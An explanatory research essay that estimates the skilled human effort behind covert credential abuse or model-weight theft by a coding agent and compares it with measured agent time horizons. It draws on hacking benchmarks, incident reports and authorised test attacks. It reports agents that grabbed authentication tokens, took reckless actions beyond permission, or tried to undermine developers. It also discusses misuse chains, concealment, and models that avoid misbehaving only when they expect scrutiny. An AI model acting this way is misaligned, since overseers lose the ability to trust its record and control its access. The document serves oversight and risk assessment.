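# How many hours of skilled human work would covert credential abuse or model-weight theft take, and can AI agents do tasks that long?

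## What is being estimated, and why it bears on an agent's restraint

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work. It reads files, runs commands, changes code and checks the result, often for long stretches without a person reviewing each step. It commonly has the same permissions as the engineer who started it, so it can open whatever the engineer can, using the same credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system).

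An agent with that access could use a credential for a purpose nobody approved, or copy data somewhere it should not go. At an AI company, the most valuable data may be a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Copying them out of their owner's control is called weight exfiltration. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built an April 2026 risk assessment around the general case of such misuse, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems.

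Suppose an agent holds an engineer's permissions for six months and never misuses them. An agent with no realistic chance of successful misuse might have left the same record whatever its dispositions, so the record's value as evidence of trustworthiness depends on how hard the misuse would have been for that agent. Hours of skilled human work are a rough but usable measure of that difficulty, because researchers already use the same unit to measure what agents can do.

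### How much a clean record shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 100 are disposed to misuse their access. An owner who knows nothing else about an agent then starts from a 10% probability that it is one of the 100. (The 10% is for illustration; nobody has measured it for any real model.)

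If a disposed agent would have tried something with probability 0.5 during the six months of observation, about 50 of the 100 disposed agents reveal themselves. That leaves 950 agents with clean records, 50 of them disposed, so the disposed share falls from 10% to about 5.3%. If success is so unlikely that a disposed agent would have tried with probability only 0.02, two agents reveal themselves, and 98 of the 998 with clean records are disposed. The share is then about 9.8%, so the owner learns almost nothing from six months of good behaviour.

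If p is the starting probability that an agent is badly disposed, and a is the probability that such an agent would have made an attempt by now, then the probability after seeing no attempt is p(1 − a)/(1 − pa). To lower the probability from 10% to 1%, a must be about 0.91, meaning the owner must be about 91% sure that a badly disposed agent would have tried by now.

Waiting longer may not help. If each period brought an independent 2% chance of an attempt, fifty clean periods would lower the 10% to about 3.9%. But an agent that holds back because the task is beyond its abilities meets the same obstacle in every period, so clean periods after the first add very little evidence.

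These calculations also assume that the owner sees every attempt. If the disposed agents again try with probability 0.5 but the owner notices only 60% of attempts, the owner identifies 30 agents, and 70 of the remaining 970 are disposed. That is 7.2%, compared with 5.3% when the owner sees every attempt. Greater skill makes disposed agents more likely to try, so the absence of an attempt is stronger evidence that an agent is not disposed. But it also makes attempts easier to hide, so an owner who sees no attempt can be less sure that none occurred.

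Real safety reviews rely on inferences of this kind. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public deployment that had brought neither major incidents nor dramatic new demonstrations of capability. The lack of such demonstrations is reassuring about what the model could do. But if the model was less able to cause a major incident, the lack of incidents is weaker evidence about whether it was disposed to cause one.

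Task difficulty also becomes less reassuring as agents improve. In a pilot sabotage risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found its evidence most reassuring about harms that would need long, highly reliable execution and the evasion of detection. The company has since raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment for February to July.

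### What the agent believes about its chances

Whether an agent attempts a task depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and that estimate can be wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied this with harmless coding work. They offered each model a sequence of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but its decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned from their losses and began to decline contracts, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed.

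This overconfidence makes a clean record stronger evidence of restraint than the agent's ability alone would suggest. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding but believes it has a 60% chance. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the agent goes ahead and usually fails, perhaps where its owner can see. If it expects failure to be nine times as bad as success is good, it would need to believe it had a 90% chance, so it declines. Misuse is probably closer to the second case, since discovery could lead to retraining or shutdown. Barkan and colleagues also found the models averse to risk, which makes such attempts less likely still. Their experiment therefore gives good grounds for expecting some attempts that have little chance of success, but much weaker grounds when the agent has far more to lose than to gain.

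Later models still overestimate what they can do. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from several families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 mathematics problems and let them choose whether to solve or delegate each one. The models kept more problems than they could solve, and some kept nearly all of them. In a case closer to misuse, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw a Claude 4 model try to undermine its developers' intentions in ways that would probably not have worked in practice.

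If models become better judges of their own ability, they should make fewer of these attempts at tasks they can't do, and we will then learn less from their restraint on such tasks than we do now.

Difficulty is only one reason an agent might hold back. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has warned in its work on scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend, that a model could earn perfect scores in training against scheming merely by avoiding misbehaviour when it expects scrutiny. Such a model would be unlikely to attempt even an easy task while observed, and no estimate of the task's length in hours would reveal this.

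Real records are also less clean than the imagined one. Anthropic reported "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 in internal pilot use, according to NDTV, an Indian news outlet. Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, describes occasional reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its study of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their permission to finish a job, but they are poor evidence about covert misuse, in which an agent pursues something its user did not ask for and hides what it has done.

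### The stages of a misuse chain

A misuse chain is a sequence of unauthorised steps that starts from access the agent already has and ends in a harmful result. Broadly, it has five stages. The agent learns which systems exist, what they hold and who may use them. It gains wider rights than its owner gave it, known as privilege escalation. It finds the data it is after, then moves the data out. It also avoids leaving traces or removes them.

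The difficulty of each stage varies widely from case to case. Credential abuse can be quick when an agent's ordinary permissions already expose a credential that opens something else, because the agent needs no further rights and a credential is a line of text that takes no time to move. Model weights form a very large file, and a careful owner keeps them behind tighter controls than ordinary code, so gaining access and moving the file are both serious obstacles. Concealment comes last in the list, but it makes all the other stages slower, because a step takes more thought and time when it has to escape notice.

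An outside attacker has to find a way in, obtain a first working account and keep a connection alive while learning an unfamiliar network, and may spend weeks on this without success. An agent with real access can skip these steps because it already has a genuine account, runs commands inside the network, and has seen some of the code and documentation in its daily work. The full length of an outside attack therefore overstates the work the agent would face.

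Inside access does not remove the boundary between an engineer's permissions and those needed to reach the most sensitive data. It also has a drawback for the agent, which acts under a known identity on systems whose owner keeps the logs and can end the session at any moment.

### Four kinds of time

Accounts of intrusions and accounts of AI ability both give times in hours and days, but those times often measure different things. In a hypothetical case, a skilled person copies a protected one-terabyte file out of a company. The person works at the keyboard for 12 hours in total, but three weeks pass between the first step and the last, most of them spent waiting. The copying runs unattended and takes a little more than two hours at one gigabit per second, or over nine days at ten megabits per second. An agent doing the same work might spend three hours on it, not counting the waiting and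 the copying.

The 12 hours are the task's human-equivalent duration, which is the active work time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long a machine takes. This is the figure to compare with measurements of agents because, unlike machine time, it tracks the task's difficulty.

The three weeks are elapsed time. Elapsed time matters a good deal to defenders, because each day gives them another chance to notice the intruder, but it is a poor guide to effort. An intruder who stays inside a network for 200 days has not done 200 days of work, and an estimate that counted the whole stay as work would put the task far beyond what any agent can do.

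The agent's running time, three hours in the example, instead understates the human work involved. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. A task that an agent finishes in an hour may therefore take a person most of a day. Running time is still useful for judging how quickly an owner would have to respond.

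Transfer time depends mainly on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. Skill does little to shorten it, and an owner can lengthen it by limiting outgoing traffic. Counting those hours as human work would make stealing a large file look harder than it is, when the long transfer only makes it slower.

### The time horizon

An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the people took.

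In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, one of the paper's co-authors illustrates the range of task lengths. Picking out which of several files probably contains a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

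A 50% horizon of four hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed four times in five. It is always shorter, because an agent is more dependable on easier work. Neither figure measures how long the agent can run unattended. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. In the same note, METR stresses that the estimates are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

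An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but its success rate varies between tasks of that length. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that can retry unnoticed gains from repetition only on the mixed third.

The 80% horizon is a better measure for an agent that gets only one try and would face severe consequences for failing, though even that may overstate how long a task it can reliably complete. A 99% horizon would be better still, but METR says measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

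METR's task times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so METR likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the system would be faster. An estimate for a misuse chain therefore has to assume a worker who is also new to the system, or the chain will look shorter than it is, and so easier for an agent.

The other convention is that METR does not count work as one long task if many people could split it up and do it at the same time. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore do not make a 1,000-hour task, and the same rule applies to searching an enormous body of text for one item. Parts of a misuse chain are like that search, and many copies of an agent could divide them up. Working through an unfamiliar system of permissions has to happen in order, because each result changes what to do next. A time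 horizon measures hours of this sequential work.

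## Timing skilled people on hacking tasks and simulated networks

Every time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so errors in those human times carry over into the agent's score. For a misuse chain, the most relevant human times come from offensive security, where researchers give skilled people a system with a weakness and time how long they take to exploit it. These tests require some of the same skills as credential abuse and weight theft, including working out how a system fits together and gaining broader access to it. Because conditions are controlled, researchers can also tell when the work started and stopped.

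Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that security competitions made popular. The player connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a short piece of text, the flag, hidden somewhere on it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about testing AI models, gives two reasons researchers like the format. A program can grade an attempt by checking whether the text matches, and a public competition provides ready-made human times, because hundreds of people may already have tried the challenge. But players post their solutions online, so the solutions may be in an AI model's training data.

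Ghanem was speaking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release. AISI commissions challenges to fit the risks it wants to test for. Not many people have already attempted these challenges, so AISI has to find people to solve them.

### What AISI has timed

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the fullest account of these human times, covering its narrow cyber suite. Each task is self-contained and requires the solver to find and exploit a weakness, for example by taking a program apart to see how it works or by attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest it uses experts' estimates, which it warns could be too high or too low. This is an improvement on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from late 2025, which used expert estimates for the lengths of its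 cyber tasks.

Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a misuse chain. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has just a few timings for the six, so one unusually quick or slow person can shift a task's recorded length by hours. Recent models already complete almost all of these tasks, so the suite can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the models began to fail.

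### Times borrowed from competitions

Researchers outside government have mostly started from competition records. Sean Peters, a software engineer, made an early, self-funded attempt to apply METR's method to hacking. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five sets of tasks whose human completion times ranged from half a second to 25 hours. The shortest tasks were mostly single terminal commands, some of which Peters timed by completing them by hand. The longer ones all came from capture-the-flag competitions.

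Only one of the five sets, CyBench, had recorded times. These were first-solve times, or how long the first successful team in the original competition took to submit the flag. One representative task had a first-solve time of about 7.5 hours. For two other competition sets, one aimed largely at school pupils and the other at university students, Peters made a few estimates, had an AI model produce more, reviewed them and repeated the process, using CyBench tasks as reference points. Peters reported relying heavily on the model as tasks grew longer and more complex, and thought a security professional would have produced much better estimates.

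First-solve times are shorter than typical solve times because they record the fastest of many teams. Suppose a typical team needs eight hours for a challenge, and about two thirds of teams would take between four and 16 hours. If 100 teams enter, the fastest will probably finish in about an hour and a half. If 1,000 enter, the fastest will probably need less than an hour, even though the challenge is no easier. These estimates assume that solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

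Teamwork also makes first-solve times understate the work involved, since five people who share a problem for two hours may put in ten hours between them. But a team may work through the problems in sequence, so the time before it submits a flag can include hours spent on other problems. The longest first solve in CyBench, at 25 hours, may well include other problems and some sleep. For most tasks, the effect of timing only the fastest team probably outweighs this, so first-solve times understate what a typical expert would need. This is less certain for the longest tasks.

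The bias also affected tasks outside CyBench, because Peters used those times to judge their length. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software work. After readers pointed out the problem with first-solve times, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the gap. AISI used expert estimates for its own tasks and put the cyber horizon at over an hour for the same period. The human times can't account for all of that difference, because the tasks differed and Peters gave each model one attempt with a tight limit on the number of actions. A tenfold disagreement about models of the same generation is still a good reason to check where the human times came from before relying on a horizon.

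Timing a larger group of competitors avoids dependence on one exceptional team, but the result still depends on which teams are chosen. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from the top 1% of teams, a few dozen in all, in Cyber Apocalypse, an annual competition in which 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. These times should vary less than the time of the first team to solve a challenge, but most working professionals would probably be slower.

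### The Lyptus study

In a November 2025 update, written while Jack Payne was extending the project, Peters planned to replace the weakest of these times with paid estimates from professionals, reconciled with first-solve records where those existed. The plan also added tasks based on flaws in real software, because every long task in the original study had been a competition puzzle. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published its study in 2026.

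According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, Lyptus drew on seven existing task sets: Peters's original five, plus CVEBench and CyberGym, which supplied the flaws in real software. The study produced a dataset of 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Some of the human times therefore had a firmer basis than a software engineer's judgement and an AI model's guesses.

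It is less clear how much of the work the professionals actually timed. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research asked each person for at least 6 to 12 hours, and for up to 30 or more from those whose skills were a strong match. It offered up to $100 an hour, and people could also choose to volunteer. On the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters later put spending on expert participants at about $10,000.

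At the top rate, that sum pays for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes for each of the 291 tasks. If all ten people had worked 30 hours, the average would have been about an hour per task. Many of the tasks are terminal commands that take seconds or minutes, which leaves more time for the others. But 300 hours would have covered only a limited number of six-hour tasks, particularly if more than one person tried each. The professionals probably timed some tasks and used that experience to correct estimates for the rest.

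*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, puts the study's longest task at about 6.8 hours. If that is right, no task in the study takes a full working day, and any time horizon above 6.8 hours is an extrapolation. The summary also puts the longest CyBench task at 6.3 hours, far below the 25 hours in Peters's version. Lyptus may have left out the longest tasks, or its professionals may have judged that those tasks involved much less work than the competition times suggested.

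### People who do not finish

Lyptus matched its experts to tasks they were likely to be good at. RAND, an American research organisation, studied less skilled people in a trial that AISI commissioned. Most of them did not finish the harder tasks, so they had no completion times for those tasks.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 participants, some novices and others with technical skills, challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half could use AI models. The challenges formed three end-to-end attack chains, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

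Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants had eight hours for these challenges, and that even technical users, some with a background in security, found the harder ones very difficult. The harder challenges should not be recorded as eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is only a lower limit for participants who failed, some of whom would never have finished however long they had, and an expert might need much less. AI agents later solved each challenge in under an hour of running time.

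The time a task takes a skilled person depends on who counts as skilled. AISI's expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and its apprentice-level tasks less than one. Someone with a year's experience may take longer than an expert on an expert-level task, or may never finish it because they lack some necessary knowledge. A single figure in hours therefore makes sense only for people who already have the necessary skills or can learn them during the task.

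RAND's speed results have a related problem, which is that they compare different sets of people. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. If AI did help weaker novices finish, they were probably slow and lowered the AI group's average speed. AI could then make a given novice more than 2.2 times as fast.

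### A simulated corporate network

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, but the steps of a misuse chain depend on one another. AISI tests dependent steps with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network. Taking it over involves 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it.

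In the range, the attacker starts with access to the network, so the exercise is closer to misuse by an agent than a full outside attack would be. But the attacker has to take over the whole network, and an agent that wanted one credential or file could stop much sooner. An agent might also start with better access than the range provides.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a commentary on the same results, attributes an estimate of 14 hours to AISI. Neither explains the difference. The 20-hour figure is the better one to use because it comes directly from AISI, but 14 hours can't be ruled out. Both figures are estimates, so the evidence here is weaker than for a task on which AISI has timed people.

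Spread over the 32 steps, 20 hours averages about 38 minutes a step, and 14 hours about 26 minutes. Individual steps would vary widely, and a person might be stuck on one for most of a day. AISI leaves its ranges out of its time horizon calculations because it has only two, too few to fit a curve.

The range also lacks much of what would slow down an intruder in a well-run company. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. A person attacking such a network can take the quickest route even if it is conspicuous, so the 20 hours include almost no time for concealment. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues also argue that future tests need active defenders, although such tests are harder to build and their results depend on the defenders'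 skill.

Real organisations also have features that are hard to simulate. Ghanem describes attacking a corporate network as open-ended exploration, in which an attacker may chain together several weaknesses and find that they lead nowhere. Much of this work is too boring to put in a competition, and AISI began building ranges partly to capture it. But a range's designers build in a route to the end, while a real company's files and permissions have built up over years, often with little documentation, and may not contain a route.

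These differences will usually add hours, but they can also remove them. For example, a company may have left a powerful credential in a shared folder, which would let an agent skip several steps that a range's designers made compulsory. A real misuse chain could therefore take more or less than 20 hours, but that is a reasonable starting estimate for taking over a small, undefended network without having to hide.

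### Which way the errors push

Some errors come from how researchers combine several people's times into one figure. METR, whose method Peters and Lyptus borrowed, generally takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so two hours and eight hours give four hours instead of the ordinary average of five. This stops one very slow person from dominating the result.

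Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Four finish, in three, four, five and six hours, and the other six run out of time. The recorded length is about 4.4 hours (the geometric mean of the four finishing times), although most of the experts were still not done after eight. The error probably grows with task length, because more people fail or give up on long tasks, so it would be largest for the tasks that most resemble a misuse chain.

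METR times people who are new to the task, which lengthens its estimates, while dropping failures shortens them. We have no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. A newcomer might spend the first two hours getting oriented whether the task lasts four hours or forty, but failures become more common as tasks get longer.

Experts who judge a task by reading its solution may underestimate how long it takes, because they see the route that worked and forget to allow for dead ends. Experts may also overestimate the time if they have watched colleagues struggle with similar problems. Independent errors like these partly cancel out across a large set of tasks, but much less across six long tasks and hardly at all for a single range. Adding more tasks doesn't help if all the estimates come from people with the same habits.

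The choice of experts tends to make recorded times shorter. Competition winners are fast, and Lyptus offered professionals tasks that suited their skills. AISI acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. Someone who is quick at reverse-engineering programs may be slow at understanding a network's permissions, so one person would need longer to complete every stage of a chain than the sum of the best specialists' times.

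How much these timing errors matter depends on whether they affect the agent's horizon and the estimate for the chain equally. If all recorded times are half what they should be, an agent with a measured horizon of four hours really has an eight-hour one, and a chain estimated at 12 hours really takes 24. The chain is three times as long as the horizon either way, so the error doesn't change the comparison.

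The comparison fails when the two figures come from different kinds of timing. If the agent's time horizon is based on the fastest competition teams, but the time for the attack chain is based on what an ordinary professional would need, the agent looks less capable than it is, and its owner may wrongly assume that it can't carry out the misuse. If the chain was timed on a simulated network with no defenders, but the real network has good ones, the misuse looks easier than it is, and the owner may give the agent too much credit for restraint.

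## What real intrusions, insider cases and authorised test attacks reveal about human effort

AISI's estimate of 20 hours to take over a simulated corporate network assumes that nobody is defending it. Real networks have defenders, forgotten accounts and years of accumulated mistakes, so the records of real intrusions that security firms publish every year are a useful check on the estimate. The times in these records come from traces the intruders left, which show when something happened but not how long anyone worked on it.

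### What incident responders measure

Incident responders investigate break-ins, usually after they have happened. They reconstruct a timeline of each break-in from logs and other evidence, and their firms publish a few standard intervals from these timelines.

Dwell time runs from the start of an intrusion until someone detects it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the Google-owned firm's investigations during 2025, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days, from 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Most of these cases came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median for those customers was two days, compared with five for organisations that called in Sophos' incident response team. Dwell time therefore depends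 heavily on how closely the defenders are watching, and an intruder may have finished the work long before anyone notices.

Breakout time runs from an intruder's entry to their first move to another machine, so it leaves out any preparation done before entry. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Nobody can explore an unfamiliar network and choose a target in 27 seconds, so the intruder in the fastest case must have prepared the move beforehand and let software carry it out.

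Some criminal groups break in and then pass their access to another group, and the time this takes is an even weaker guide to effort. Mandiant found that the median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the firm's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

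The time from entry to data theft covers more of a misuse chain than the other intervals. In the Sophos cases it was about 79 hours. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, gives a figure of 72 minutes, but only for the fastest cases.

Even these figures are elapsed times rather than hours of work. Over 79 hours, an intruder working eight hours a day would put in about 26 hours, one working two hours a day would put in fewer than seven, and three people taking shifts could work all 79. Intruders probably spent some of that time waiting deliberately, since Sophos found that 79% of data thefts took place outside business hours.

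These intervals mostly describe human intruders using ordinary scripts. Palo Alto Networks attributes some of the recent speed-up to AI, but Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its year of casework. It was a faked video, which the target reported before it caused any harm.

### Quick thefts with valid credentials

Intruders who start with a working account can be very quick. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity and access management played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations, and that intruders more often logged in with stolen credentials than broke in. In the Sophos cases, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organisations use to manage accounts and their rights. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports an intrusion in which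 data theft began within four minutes of entry.

A coding agent also starts with a valid account, so these cases are good evidence about the shortest misuse chains. If the account already gives access to the data, or to something that does, the work after entry can take a skilled person minutes or a few hours.

They are much weaker evidence about weight exfiltration, because most criminals can choose both their victims and what they take. Sophos observes that intruders who fail to deploy ransomware often steal data anyway, hoping to sell it or use it for extortion. An intruder who will settle for any saleable data can finish much sooner than one who needs a particular, closely guarded file.

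Many criminals may also lose little if they are noticed once they have the data, for instance because they are in another country. In the Sophos cases, the theft came only 1.87 hours before detection, perhaps because the copying was conspicuous or because ransomware followed it. An agent has more to lose from being discovered, so it would have more reason to spend time on concealment, and its chain would take longer than the criminal's.

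### The SolarWinds campaign

Espionage campaigns can last for months or years. Sella Nevo, director of the Meselson Center at RAND, describes one of the best known in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The campaign began in 2019, when intruders tampered with software updates from SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 organisations installed an update containing a backdoor. The intruders, probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, then targeted more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments.

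Inside each target, the intruders' software did nothing for about two weeks. It then contacted its operators, who told it what to copy and how to spread to other machines. According to Nevo, a person controlled each of these intrusions by hand. The group had an estimated 14 months of access before anyone caught it.

Fourteen months is more than 10,000 hours of elapsed time, but the attackers could have done far fewer hours of work inside each victim's network or, with a big enough team, about as many. Ten people working full time for 14 months would put in about 24,000 hours, or 120 hours for each of 200 victims. A hundred people would put in 1,200 hours per victim. These averages include the work of compromising SolarWinds itself, which an agent with inside access would not have to do.

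The length of the campaign also reflects its purpose. A spy agency that wants next month's emails has to stay in the network until next month, even if getting in took a week, while someone stealing finished model weights needs to copy them only once. The two quiet weeks required no human work but would add two weeks to any dwell time.

### Insiders with genuine accounts

The closest human parallel to a misbehaving agent is an employee who uses a genuine account for something the employer has not approved. Mandiant has investigated many cases of North Korean IT workers, who typically use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Their median dwell time, or time before detection, was 122 days, the same as for espionage. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, Kutscher (2026) describes both espionage groups and insider threats as putting persistence ahead of speed.

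The 122 days contain about 87 working days, or roughly 700 hours at eight hours a day. But these workers presumably spend much of that time on ordinary work for the employer. If a worker writes code for four months and steals a folder in one afternoon, the dwell time is still four months. The employer may also have discovered the false identity without finding any theft.

The same problem arises when an insider copies files a few at a time. Fifteen minutes of copying a week for a year adds up to only 13 hours. Spreading out the copying prolongs the theft without making it much harder, particularly if the employee can already open the files from their ordinary account. An agent doing useful work every day would have similar cover, although its owner may keep a fuller record of its actions than an employer keeps of a person's.

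### Authorised test attacks

Authorised test attacks provide better evidence of effort, because a professional team carries them out over a set period. In these exercises, known as red teaming, the testers attack an organisation's live systems, usually without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. People still did most of this work in early 2025. The British and international firms interviewed then for DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's technology department, were sceptical of AI and relied on manual work by specialists.

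The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for authorised test attacks on large banks, insurers and other financial firms. An external team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years' experience each. The attack phase should last at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert.

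If the testers get stuck, that group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so they can attempt the next stage. A test with a leg-up can therefore resemble misuse by an agent that already has access, but it would understate the work an outsider would need to reach the same stage.

CBEST, the UK's scheme for financial firms, more often tests inside access deliberately. Malicious insiders are one of the three main types of attacker it simulates, according to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic*. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about 14 weeks for the testing phase, including planning and review. Whole projects average 9 to 12 months, but much of that time is spent hiring the testers, gathering intelligence and following up the results.

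The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) describes an eight-month test of a large federal agency, in which its team broke in by two separate routes. On the first route, the team took complete control of one part of the network but could not get into the Windows part because it lacked the credentials. On the second, it found administrators' credentials that someone had left unsecured, and took control of the whole Windows network. That one careless mistake explains why the same skilled team got further on the second route.

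The agency's defenders noticed none of this. According to SecurityWeek, CISA told them about the intrusion five months after the exercise began. The team spent only part of that time trying to stay hidden. Once it had met its first objectives, it began using a wider range of tools to try to attract attention. It also left the system logs intact for the defenders to study later, so the exercise did not include the work of deleting them.

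CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. Within a week of getting in, the testers had reached several servers. After about two weeks, they controlled a domain controller (a server that checks logins for a Windows network) and could move to almost any Windows machine in the organisation.

These defenders did notice some of the activity, after CISA had warned the organisation about the weakness its team had used to get in. Over several weeks they removed the team's access to all but four machines, and the team had to spend time rebuilding it. The team and its contacts at the organisation, who knew about the test, then decided that the defenders should stop blocking the team so that the test could continue. Even then, the team found no route to the network that held the organisation's industrial equipment, so there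 is no completion time for that target, just as there is none when an expert gives up on a hacking challenge.

### Converting weeks into person-hours

The hours for each test in the table are calculated for a team of three, which is the European minimum for an external team and an assumption for the British and American tests. The higher total is based on an assumed 40 hours a week per person, and the lower on 20, to allow for meetings, reports, other work and waiting for approvals.

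| Test and period | Weeks | Person-hours at 20 hours a week each | Person-hours at 40 hours a week each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| European Commission rules, minimum attack phase | 12 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Bank of England scheme, typical testing phase | 14 | 840 | 1,680 |
| CISA federal agency test, until the defenders were told | about 22 | 1,320 | 2,640 |
| CISA infrastructure test, entry to domain controller | 2 | 120 | 240 |

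The three larger totals cover much more than a single misuse chain. A full test can include breaking in from outside, several attack scenarios and a lot of paperwork. If three testers spent a third of a 12-week test breaking in, they would have eight weeks left to pursue, say, three separate objectives. At 20 hours a week each, they would spend 480 hours inside the network, or 160 hours per objective.

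The infrastructure test needs less adjustment because both ends of the two-week period are known. It began on a web server outside the main internal network, which is probably a worse starting position than an engineer's account. The work took 40 hours if one person did it all at 20 hours a week, or 240 hours if three people worked full time. That is two to 12 times AISI's 20 hours for its simulated network. We would expect the test to take longer because the real network was larger and the team had to try to stay hidden.

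When people work in parallel, their total person-hours can also exceed the length of the longest sequence of dependent steps, which is what a time horizon measures. If three testers each worked the same 80 hours over two weeks, the total would be 240 person-hours, but no sequence of dependent steps could have taken more than 80 hours.

Professional testers do some work that a real intruder would skip. They must avoid damaging live systems, stay within the law and, under the European rules, remove their tools and restore what they changed. These duties lengthen the test, while leg-ups and help from the organisation shorten it, so the totals are rough.

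### Intrusions missing from the records

Incident reports include only intrusions that someone noticed, and quick, noisy ones are easier to notice. If investigators learned of 80 out of 100 quick thefts but only 20 out of 100 slow, careful ones, quick thefts would make up 80% of the records but only half of all the thefts.

Mandiant found that attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14% of its 2025 investigations, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, where the attacker has to make contact to demand payment. A spy or a disloyal employee has no reason to tell the victim. The median dwell time can even rise when defenders improve, if they start finding old intrusions they would previously have missed.

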